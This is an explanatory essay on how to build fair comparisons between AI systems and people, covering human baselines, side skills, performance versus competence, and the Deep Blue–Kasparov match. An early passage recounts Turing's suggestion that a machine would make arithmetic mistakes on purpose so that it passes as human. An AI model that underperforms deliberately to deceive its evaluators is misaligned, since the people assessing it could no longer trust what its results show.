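# How fair comparisons between AI systems and humans are built

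## What a fair comparison between a person and a machine requires

Researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it a task that people also do, such as an exam or a game, and comparing the scores. When the system scores higher, its makers or the press may call it "superhuman". How much that word means depends on what the task required and the conditions under which each side worked.

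In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Typing keeps physical differences from affecting the result. Turing did not want "to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane" or a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest.

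Arithmetic was harder to keep out of the comparison. Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at sums. An interrogator could also set a few sums and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied to that objection that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In the paper's sample dialogue, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621, which is 100 too low. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* interprets the error as deliberate.

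A machine can do well in Turing's imitation game only by hiding something it does better than people. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, criticizes the whole test for this. Turing anticipated the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called it "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passed anyway. His answer is fair as far as it goes, but it means that passing is some evidence that a machine thinks, while failing is very little evidence that it doesn't.

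*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018) reprints part of a 1947 lecture in which Turing asked for "fair play" for machines "when testing their I.Q." Turing said that a mathematician who blunders while trying out a new method gets another chance, while a machine would probably be "allowed no mercy". Estrada reads this as a demand that machines be judged by the same standard as people doing the same task.

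A fair comparison also depends on which person is chosen. In 1948 Turing described a small experiment in which a chess player faces either another player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand, and has to guess which. The human players were to be "rather poor". Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, conjecture that Turing chose weak players because they work more like the machine, depending more on searching through moves, while strong players depend more on recognising familiar positions. Whatever his reason, using a grandmaster instead would have made it a different experiment.

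### The terms

The *target ability* is the ability a task's designer wants to measure. For a set of math word problems, it might be reasoning. A *side skill* is one the task also requires but the designer is not trying to measure, such as the arithmetic needed to finish a word problem. A *human-hard skill* is one that is hard for people but very easy for machines, such as exact recall of a long document.

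People who write school tests make much the same distinction. The National Academies' *Articulating Validation Arguments*, a chapter on the national assessment of American schoolchildren (NAEP), separates "target" from "ancillary" skills and counts seeing the question as ancillary. A pupil with poor eyesight who fails a reading test in small print may still read well. The *Assessment Glossary* of the NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines a fair test partly by how little such extraneous factors affect scores.

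The *human baseline* is the human score that evaluators compare with a machine's score on the same task. If radiologists find 85% of the fractures in a set of X-rays, 85% is the baseline for a program that reads the same set.

*Test conditions* are the information, instructions, practice, tools, time and attempts that each side gets. An open-book exam and a closed-book exam can have the same questions but different test conditions. Papers that report human baselines often leave these conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for systems that interpret images, and of the 49 that reported a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, developers should report any important difference between the test given to the model and the one given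 to people.

A *handicapped baseline* is a human or machine score lowered by test conditions that the other side did not face or that the real task does not impose. For example, a translator's score on a test without a dictionary is a handicapped baseline if translators have dictionaries at work.

A machine can also be put at a disadvantage by its *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. A language model that plays chess, for instance, needs a harness to turn the board into text and the model's reply into a move. If the harness drops the record of earlier moves, the resulting score is a handicapped baseline.

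*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways in which conditions can differ when a person and a machine play a game. The two sides may receive different input, or differ in the actions available to them and in how fast and precisely they can act. They may also differ in practice at the game, access to knowledge compiled by others (such as a book of chess openings) and computing power. Only the human is exposed to fear and fatigue. People also had a large advantage in common sense when the paper appeared, such as knowing that dragons are usually dangerous and coins usually worth collecting. Canaan and colleagues also note that contests between humans regulate the body, with weight classes and bans on drugs, but treat a better memory or steadier nerves as part of being a good player. Yet spectators may call it unfair when a machine has the mental advantages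 they admire in a human champion.

### A worked example

Suppose a problem needs correct reasoning and then 20 steps of arithmetic. A person reasons correctly 90% of the time and gets each step right 98% of the time. The person's chance of a right answer is

0.9 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.60.

A machine that reasons correctly 70% of the time and never miscalculates succeeds 70% of the time. If a person without a calculator succeeds 60% of the time, the machine wins by ten points. But if the same person succeeds 90% of the time with a calculator, the person reasons better than the machine, and the first comparison ranks their reasoning in the wrong order.

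The length of the sums determines who wins here, even though neither the person nor the machine reasons differently when it changes. The person scores 71% on sums with 12 steps, just ahead of the machine, but 69% on sums with 13 steps, which puts the machine in the lead.

The example assumes that errors are independent, which allows the accuracies to be multiplied. Real slips may cluster, for instance when the person is tired. In the extreme case, the person gets either every step of a problem wrong or none of them. Accuracy per step is still 98%, but 98% of the problems are now free of slips, so the person scores 88% and beats the machine without a calculator. A link between reasoning errors and arithmetic slips would matter less. Even if the slips fell as far as possible on problems where the reasoning had already failed, the person would score only 67%.

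The other assumption is that the side skill is separable, so that a calculator changes only the arithmetic. This assumption can be wrong in either direction. Long sums take up attention, and a person free of them might reason correctly more than 90% of the time. Or working the sums by hand may help the person notice a mistake in the reasoning, for example when the answer is coming out as a negative number of buses. An examiner who sees only the final 60% cannot tell whether either effect is present. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, recommends testing the side skill by itself to establish how much of a score depends on it.

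GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, was meant to test reasoning. Its creators saw that arithmetic could distort the results, so they gave the model a calculator. A language model without tools writes out a sum piece by piece, as it writes prose, and can choose the right method but still get the multiplication wrong. Arithmetic is harder for a person than for a pocket calculator, but a designer has to check whether it is also harder for a person than for the particular machine being tested.

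### Four repairs

A designer who finds a side skill distorting the result can remove it from the task, give the machine human limits, lift the limits on the person or the machine, or match a resource such as time or money. On the numbers above, the repairs give these scores:

| Conditions | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 60% | 70% |
| No arithmetic in the task | 90% | 70% |
| Machine slips as often as the person | 60% | 47% |
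| Person has a calculator | 90% | 70% |
| Both get extra time, and the person finds half the slips | 74% | 70% |

Where possible, the cleanest option is to remove the need for the extra skill. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest that the test-taker could hand in an expression, such as 12 × 37 + 5, and let the scoring program calculate the result. Exam setters do something similar when they choose numbers that keep the sums easy for pupils without calculators, as in the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The drawback is that the test no longer measures the skill it leaves out. Bean and colleagues warn that results on AIME problems would not predict how a language model does with larger numbers.

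The deliberate mistakes Turing suggested a machine could make are an early example of giving a machine human limits. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes video game programs that receive data on every object directly, without having to look, and react with no apparent delay. Some researchers have responded by building in delays, operating errors and even "tiredness". In the worked example, adding such limits puts the person back ahead by nine to seven, the same ratio as with the calculator, though the gap is 13 points instead of 20. It is hard to decide how many limits to add. Canaan and colleagues point out that adding noise to imitate stress would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. A critic who bans every technique that seems unfair can also end up dismissing anything a machine does as mere calculation.

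They also describe the opposite extreme, in which too many limits are lifted. If the person is allowed notes, then a spare board for trying out moves, then the machine's own tables and search program, the same algorithm ends up choosing the moves on both sides. Well short of that point, the test for an aid is whether it supplies a side skill or part of the target ability, and the same aid can do either. NAEP allows calculators on about a third of its mathematics assessment and withholds them on the rest, where computation is one of the skills being measured. Reading a passage aloud to a pupil is harmless if the target is comprehension, but if the target includes turning print into words, the helper has done part of the test. The NCME glossary calls help that leaves the meaning of the score unchanged an *accommodation* and help that changes it a *modification*.

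Matching a resource means giving both sides the same amount of it and letting each use its own strengths. In the last row of the table, the person uses extra time to check the working, which raises the accuracy of each step to 99%. The machine has no slips to correct, and we assume that extra time does not improve its reasoning. It is hard to choose which resource to match. In the same number of minutes, a person and a machine do very different amounts of calculation. Energy seems more neutral, but Canaan and colleagues ask how much of a player's energy goes into the game and how much into staying alive, and whether to count the energy each side used to learn beforehand. Comparing costs is at least useful in practice, because a machine that costs several times a worker's wage will not replace the worker, however well it scores.

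### Three questions that need different designs

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison exists, because equality in all seven respects would require a machine that is more or less a human with a human past. This is a strong argument against inferring human-level intelligence from a game result. It is weaker against narrower comparisons, which need fairness only in the conditions relevant to the question being asked. Fairness also does not always require identical conditions. Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues (2013), in *A “Conditional” Sense of Fairness in Assessment*, observe that giving every examinee the same test can make the testing less fair, as it does for a pupil with poor eyesight.

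Someone choosing whether to employ an accountant or a machine wants to know which does the job better, so each should work as it would in practice, with its usual tools and at its usual price. Skills that are hard for humans count in full, because the client needs correct accounts regardless of which parts were difficult. Slowing the machine down would hide a useful advantage. But the accountant must have a calculator too. Without one, the 60% in the example is a handicapped baseline, and the machine's ten-point lead doesn't show how it compares with accountants at work.

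Realistic test conditions can interfere with a comparison of ability. The designer has to keep skills the test isn't meant to measure from affecting either score, which may mean giving the person a calculator and the machine a better harness, conditions that neither would meet in ordinary use. Even then, the score records *performance*, what a system does on the test. Inferring *competence*, the underlying capacity that the system may or may not show, requires a further argument.

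A final score doesn't reveal whether the person or the machine needed less to learn the task. In the worked example, the person would reason correctly 90% of the time and the machine 70%, whether the person had needed ten weeks of schooling or ten years. To compare learning, the designer needs a task that is new to both sides and has to count what each uses in learning to do it well. One such count is *action efficiency*, the number of moves a player needs to solve a new environment, compared with the number needed by people meeting it for the first time. It is hard to decide when the learning began. In the 1947 lecture, Turing noted that a human mathematician has always had a long training, and that nobody should expect a machine to do without one. A person who picks up an unfamiliar video game brings years of experience from other games and ordinary life, and a language model brings whatever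 it learned from its training text.

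## Arguments about what an unequal score shows

A score measures performance, but people who quote it usually want to know about competence. Psychologists who study infants and animals have worked for decades on the difference between the two, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their methods to machines.

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished knowing a language (competence) from using it (performance). Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed", and most of them can't follow "The cat the dog the boy owned chased ran away". They know how to conjugate *swim* and how clauses nest, but their attention lapses or their working memory can't hold three unfinished clauses at once. An English speaker who hears Mandarin and understands nothing fails because they don't know the language, yet a comprehension test would give both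 failures a zero.

Developmental psychologists have devised ways to test what infants know separately from what they can do. Babies drop their toys with no apparent regard for gravity, perhaps because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps because they have poor control of their hands. So experimenters designed a test that didn't require infants to use their hands. In small puppet shows, an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating object, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that the infants already knew about gravity.

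He draws three rules from such work. One is to give machines the same limits as humans. A vision program receives every pixel of an image file, while a person views the picture on a screen and sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. If the program reacts to a pattern too faint for people to see, the difference may come from the limits of human eyesight rather than from how the mind processes images. An experimenter can test this by degrading the program's input to match what the human eye takes in.

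Experimenters can also make a comparison fairer by giving humans the same limits as machines. Many image classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels, such as "school bus", "crossword puzzle" and "meatloaf". They can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background", even if that describes the picture well. A person who can answer in any words has a different task, so the experimenter gives the person the same list.

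When identical conditions would defeat the purpose of a comparison, Firestone recommends aligning the task to each species. Researchers who compare how rats, children and adults learn from rewards give the rats water, the children stickers and the adults money. Giving all three groups money would reveal nothing about how rats learn. In comparisons between humans and machines, alignment can mean choosing a separate set of test images for each.

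Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do, which he treats as separate from whether they are intelligent. Nearly all his examples are machine failures, but the reasoning applies equally to a person who loses. Someone who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head may understand multiplication perfectly. This is a reason to doubt that the person lacks the ability, but not a reason to doubt that the machine has it.

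### The picture of what people can do

A machine's failure looks bad only in comparison with how we assume people would have done, and we often overestimate people. Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for this habit in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, a paper on animal minds. It combines two errors: setting the bar for an ability at the human level, and exaggerating how well people usually perform.

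His main case is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees respond to what another chimpanzee can see when they are competing with it, but mostly not when they are cooperating. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli say this isn't real theory of mind, because that would require reasoning about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on that ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other, so much of human social life would also fail to meet the sceptics' criterion.

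Buckner takes his remedy from the philosopher David Hume, who held that when people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. Buckner reads this partly as a demand that researchers raise the same doubts about evidence for human abilities as they do about evidence for animal abilities. Researchers have often failed to do this. In many of the comparisons he cites, human subjects had a parent nearby, familiar materials and a member of their own species to deal with, while captive chimpanzees had none of these.

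Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applies the same complaint to neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most current AI. Critics say that networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people usually undercount the human examples. They would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, from many angles, and the brain later replays experiences during sleep. He thinks a fair count might be tens of thousands of examples.

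This corrects the count for toys, but a learner still gets less information about toys in general from thousands of views of one toy than from photographs of thousands of different toys. In Go, the same correction would close the gap only if Lee had replayed every game of his life 2,000 times.

The argument works better against the charge that networks are black boxes whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose between two options, get distracted, and then receive the option they turned down. Most readily give reasons for choosing it.

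In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers ask whether a language model found some trick when it does well, but seldom ask whether something got in its way when it does badly. They call the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence *auxiliary oversight*, and they describe three kinds of side factor that it misses.

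The most familiar reason a score can mislead is that the task demands something beyond the ability being tested. To find out whether a model tracks English grammar, a researcher can ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence and have it reply with 1 or 2. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that this direct comparison often gives better results. Answering questions about grammar takes more than sensitivity to grammar. Extra demands can also fall on only one side, as when human volunteers get instructions and practice and the model gets neither.

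A model may also have too little computation for the question. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks in mason jars, who had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as often as the researcher likes. With nothing else about the model or the question changed, it rated "jars" the likelier word after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" likelier after more.

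Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network formed a general method for these sums while memorised answers were still causing errors on new ones. Its test score rose only after further training had removed the memorised answers. Here there is direct evidence of a competence that the score didn't yet reflect.

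### Excuses and what they predict

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". One objection is that conditions are never ideal, so any failure can be dismissed as "mere performance" by saying that the program needed more time, the wording was confusing, or the student slept badly. Buckner warns that people can define a competence in different ways, and that a disagreement about values may then look like a disagreement about facts. His example is a group of critics who allow "real" learning only where the learner can demonstrate the result from formal definitions, which implies that children never really learn to walk. Someone defending a machine can likewise define the competence so narrowly that every failure falls outside it.

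The reply is that anyone who offers a serious excuse has to name a constraint and predict that performance will improve once it is removed. If babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, they should do better on tests that don't require them to use their hands, and they do. If a failure remains after the constraint is removed, the excuse was wrong or at least incomplete.

Two of Firestone's cases had that result. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, and the excuse was that they have the wrong vocal tract for speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned its syntax.

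The other case involves the image-recognition networks of the late 2010s. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine of them to judge whether two shapes in a simple drawing were the same, and all nine did about as well as guessing. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers whether unfairness in the test could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues had ruled out differences in acuity, people and networks had the same two labels to choose from, and the drawings show no obvious bias towards human viewers, since ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. He concludes that these networks really lacked the ability, though he allows that another test might still reveal it. The conclusion doesn't extend to networks of later design.

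So the objection has force only against someone who replaces each failed excuse with a new one, not against someone who will run the test and accept the result. No set of experiments rules out every excuse, but each failed excuse makes the next a little less plausible.

It can also be hard to remove a constraint without adding something. One dispute concerns letter puzzles, such as what MNO turns into if ABC turns into ABD. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly without a program to do the counting. Millière and Rathkopf think this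 could explain the gap.

If a model does worse on the shuffled puzzles only because it counts badly, then giving it a counting program should raise its score to about the level it reaches on the ordinary ones. But a program that can find the letter after M in a strange alphabet also carries out part of the solution, so a critic could say that it supplied the missing ability. A cleaner experiment would let the program report only positions, so that the model still has to work out which rule turns ABC into ABD. It would also test the model's counting separately, to check that it is bad enough to explain the lower score.

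Time is a harder case because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, as the operator of Turing's "paper machine" did for chess. If ideal conditions include unlimited time, then anyone who can follow written rules is competent at everything computable, and the word "competent" no longer distinguishes between people. A claim about competence therefore needs a limit, such as an hour with a pencil, but Millière and Rathkopf's definition doesn't provide one.

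They do suggest checking without scores by looking inside the system, as Nanda and colleagues did. But they warn that a circuit researchers find in a large network may contribute little to what the network does. Nobody can inspect the humans in the comparison in nearly as much detail.

### Part of intelligence or a substitute for it

Lifting a constraint makes sense only if the constraint is separate from the ability being tested, and it is not obvious that limits on memory, speed and exactness are.

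The classic argument against counting memory as intelligence uses a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that sentence and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds a conversation that opens with all three lines so far, and so on. It would do as well as a person in Turing's imitation game, but it only looks things up. Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence its replies showed belonged to the people who had written them. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the debate over whether behaviour is enough for intelligence back at least to Block's paper.

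Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. This doesn't weaken Block's argument against the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to give sensible replies, because one conceivable counterexample is enough. But since no table is large enough, a real machine that copes with an hour of unpredictable talk must be working out its replies by some more general method. Lookup is a plausible explanation only where the test is small or predictable enough for its answers to have been in the training data.

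Millière and Rathkopf draw a similar line. A system that relies on a table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't deal with a sum that isn't in the table. A network with a general method is competent even if no human adds that way, and they call the refusal to admit this *mechanistic chauvinism*. They consider the objection that the human way is the right yardstick, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and the models learned from human text. They reply that the human way is a good place to start looking but not a condition that a system must meet. If the definition of an ability included the physical material that carries it out, a silicon machine would fail by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. On this account, a machine's exactness is part of its competence as long as a general method produces it.

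In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed looking instead at how a system came by its skill. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which relates the skill a system gains to what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. The full definition averages over many tasks and weights them. With the weights left out, a task on which the system reaches the required level contributes roughly

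generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Suppose two learners reach the same standard at a new game that is equally difficult for both. One starts from nothing and needs 5,000 units of practice. The other needs 1,000 but begins with relevant knowledge worth 4,000. Anyone watching would call the second learner five times as quick, but on this measure they are equal.

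ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, adopts Chollet's view and says that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill for a system. For example, AlphaGo won its match against Lee, but if learning efficiency were measured only by skill per game played, Lee would be about 2,000 times as efficient.

The Go games Lee played are only part of the training that a comparison would have to count, however, and the rest is hard to measure. Lee also benefited from evolution, which some researchers compare to training on a very large body of data. Buckner argues that the genome has room only for general wiring principles, so specific knowledge must come from experience that nobody has counted. Researchers also have no agreed unit for adding the genome's contribution to a number of Go games.

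Memory can also either lower or raise a score on Chollet's measure. Stored answers lower it because they count as prior knowledge, but a learner that forgets nothing scores higher because it needs fewer repetitions. Speed of thought doesn't affect the score because the measure doesn't include computing time.

*On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficiency at learning new skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. That seems right. An old doctor may learn new techniques slowly but read a difficult case well after 40 years of practice. Chollet's definition counts this as skill and not intelligence, but few of the doctor's patients would agree.

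Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what we recognise as human intelligence consists of ways of coping with limits. People have little time, one brain each with a fixed capacity, and no way of copying its contents into another. A human life offers well under a million hours of experience, so people have to learn from few examples. The language model GPT-3, by contrast, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much as one person would say by talking without pause for 5,000 years. Because people can't copy what they know to each other, they need language and teaching.

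Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. A machine with enough computation can plan all the way to the end, and Griffiths thinks this is why Go experts found some programs' moves alien, since the moves served no intermediate goal a person could identify. His other example is the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and he describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

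He makes the idea precise with *rational metareasoning*, the problem of deciding how much thinking is worth doing. A reasoner picks the computation *c* that maximises

(expected value of the best action after computing *c*) − (cost of *c*).

Suppose a careful method leads to an outcome worth 95 on average, minus 30 for the effort it takes, while a rule of thumb leads to an outcome worth 80, minus 5 for effort. The rule of thumb is better, 75 to 65. If computation took a tenth of the effort, the careful method would be better, 92 to 79.5. A person who uses the rule of thumb and a machine that uses the careful method may therefore both be reasoning as well as possible, given how much effort computation takes each of them.

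This conflicts with Chomsky's starting picture, in which short working memory merely gets in the way of what people know. If people form subgoals because memory and computation are scarce, that scarcity helps explain the skill, and a person without it would think differently rather than just score better. This casts doubt on the idea that people have a pure competence underneath all their limits. It isn't a reason to avoid giving people calculators for an afternoon, since their habits of thought won't change in that time. Griffiths says that machines without these limits may be intelligent in a different "flavor", and that we should expect humanlike traits where a machine faces humanlike constraints, as a space probe does with little power and a slow link to Earth.

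In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he takes everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. If they are right, a test that takes the notebook away measures only part of Otto's mind.

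Most people who do skilled work rely on files, reference books and software somewhat as Otto relies on his notebook, so an unaided person is an odd standard for a machine to beat. The argument covers only aids that, like the notebook, are always at hand, easy to consult and trusted. A phone that someone has carried for years comes close to meeting those conditions, but an unfamiliar program that an examiner hands over that morning doesn't. The conditions don't exclude a chess engine that a player has carried and trusted for years. Someone who accepts the argument would have to treat that player and engine as one system, and a match between that system and the same engine would show little about how well humans play chess. A report of a contest therefore has to state whether the person competed alone or with their usual tools, and likewise for the machine.

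### Whether a contest could settle it

Canaan and colleagues think there will always be more of these difficulties. Each of the seven differences on their list is a matter of degree, and which ones are relevant depends on the game. Strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting, but chess would be unfair if players got their pieces according to how much they could lift. A human placed AlphaGo's stones, and using a robot arm instead would hardly have made it a better Go player or the match fairer. In a fast video game, by contrast, moving the pieces is a large part of playing. The organisers of robot soccer set limits by asking what would preserve the essence of the game. Their robots are not allowed to run much faster than people, and can talk to each other only in sounds that people could hear.

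Canaan and colleagues argue that every adjustment meant to even out a contest between a program and a person leaves some differences in place. A program that has to play from the pixels on the screen, as a person does, can still judge exactly whether an enemy is within range, which a person can only estimate. The person keeps the advantage in common sense. The differences would all disappear only if the machine were much like a human. They infer that no fair contest can settle whether an AI has human-level intelligence, and that a machine with such intelligence would have to be human or very close to it.

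The last step of that argument is unjustified. Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* performance, which means matching or exceeding human accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which means showing similar errors, doubts and disagreements. A system can have either without the other. A machine equal to a person in all seven respects would be human-like, and perhaps only something close to a human could be that, but it doesn't follow that only something close to a human could be human-level.

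Nobody expects two human competitors to be equal in every way either. Go champions differ in training, memory and nerves, but the loser can't call the match unfair for that reason. Canaan and colleagues could answer that these differences are small, while the gap between 50,000 games and 100 million is large. But that objection is about the size of the gap, which a designer can reduce.

An unfair contest can still be informative if all the unfairness is against the winner. Suppose a program wins with less practice than its opponent, slower actions, a poorer view of the board and no opening book. Those conditions couldn't explain the win, and correcting them would only strengthen the result. The same is true of a person who wins at a disadvantage. Researchers can rarely put the winner at a disadvantage in every respect, least of all in computing power. But even if no contest is completely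 fair, some can support a conclusion about who is better.

A different argument in the same paper is stronger. When a person plays Go brilliantly, spectators reasonably expect that the person could also manage on a board of another size, play to lose, or learn to play chess passably. Most game programs of the time could do none of this without further training. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have needed complete reprogramming to play anything else. We can infer general ability from one skill in people because their skills tend to occur together, but researchers would have to establish whether this is true for each kind of machine. Testing a program on a large set of games that are new to it would give some evidence of this, but a single game of Go would not, even if it were perfectly fair.

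Some people would say that only the outcome matters, not whether the comparison was fair. Canaan and colleagues report such a defence of AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II and was criticised for controlling many units at once with inhuman efficiency. A commentator named Huang replied that the research was meant to produce techniques for complex real-world problems, so it was good that the program had found a strategy that made the most of its advantages. Canaan and colleagues partly agree, since a machine that can take in more information and act more often than a person may be useful in practical work. A popular definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also based on outcomes, describing it as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize calls that a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

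The outcome view is correct if the job is exactly the one in the test and the score accounts for price and mistakes. As an account of intelligence, though, it faces an objection from Block's machine, which gets every outcome right for an hour but which Block argues is not intelligent.

An unequal score is also a weak basis for prediction, which even a practical buyer needs. In the example of a reasoning problem with a sum attached, the machine beat the person on sums of 13 steps and lost on sums of 12. A buyer who knows only that the machine won cannot tell which kind of problem will come next. AlphaStar's wins were good evidence about work that requires many precise actions a minute. To learn about its planning, an experimenter would have to slow its actions to a human pace and see whether it still won.

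## Public matches and contests played under negotiated rules

A public match between a champion and a machine is a bit like a case report in medicine, in that it provides detailed evidence about one event, usually with no repeat and no control group. The two sides negotiate the test conditions beforehand, so the rules matter as much as the score in interpreting the result.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

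IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York in May 1997. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, appointed an arbiter whom both sides had to accept. IBM was both the sponsor and Kasparov's opponent, so it paid all the neutral officials, as Schaeffer and Plaat point out in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. They don't doubt the officials' honesty, and they note that the arrangement hadn't bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he beat an earlier version of the machine 4–2.

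Kasparov and Deep Blue each had two hours for their first 40 moves, an hour for the next 20 and half an hour for the rest, but little else was equal. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and took its early moves from a stored library of openings. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that grandmasters had helped choose the openings. Champions memorise openings too, so the library differed from Kasparov's own preparation mainly in that none of it could be forgotten. Canaan and colleagues quote the IBM team as saying that it prepared most deeply for the openings it expected from Kasparov, and that none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match.

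The library may still have hurt Kasparov indirectly. He chose unusual openings to take the computer into unfamiliar positions early. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), this made him play against his better instincts, which he later called a mistake.

Kasparov also had no games by the new version to study. IBM's team could look up his whole career, since anyone could buy discs with hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games. Fine's *Deep Blue wins in final game of match* reports that the rules of competitive chess would have obliged IBM to share the machine's earlier games and to leave it unchanged during the match. The 1996 match suggests how much studying the machine's play could matter. Kasparov lost the first game, studied how the program played, and won three of the remaining five. In 1997 he prepared for something like a commercial chess program, but Deep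 Blue turned out to be much better.

IBM could also change the machine during the match. *A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005) reproduces the rules, which let IBM replace any hardware or software whenever it wasn't Kasparov's turn to move. If engineers had to work in the playing hall, he got five extra minutes for the disturbance. A human player also changes between games, and Kasparov had a grandmaster and a computer adviser to help him, which made the arrangement less one-sided. But it meant he couldn't count on a weakness he found in one game still being there in the next.

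Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second. Three draws followed, and Deep Blue won the last game and the match, 3½–2½. Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw. If he had drawn it and nothing else had changed, the match would have ended 3–3. In the sixth game he made a well-known opening blunder on move seven and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat admired the program, but they thought that Kasparov had played better chess and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other top grandmasters. Going into the last game, Campbell had still expected a drawn match. IBM declined a rematch.

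During the match, Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened in the second game, when the machine chose a quiet positional move over an immediate gain. Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation, that the program spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, calculated that its first choice was worse than it had looked, and switched. IBM didn't give Kasparov the full printouts of the machine's calculations, so he couldn't check. *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017) records that he accepted twenty years later that there had been no cheating.

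Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, tried to find out whether Deep Blue won because of its speed by using Fritz, a commercial program about 1,000 times less powerful. Within a minute or so of analysis, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue 80% of the time. It took six to eight hours to find most of the others, and it never found about 1%. Friedel concluded that the programming mattered and Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second did not, but his figures don't really support that. Many chess moves are obvious to any strong player, so 80% agreement is weak evidence, and the moves that took Fritz hours are ones it could not have found in a real game. On those moves, speed may have mattered a great deal.

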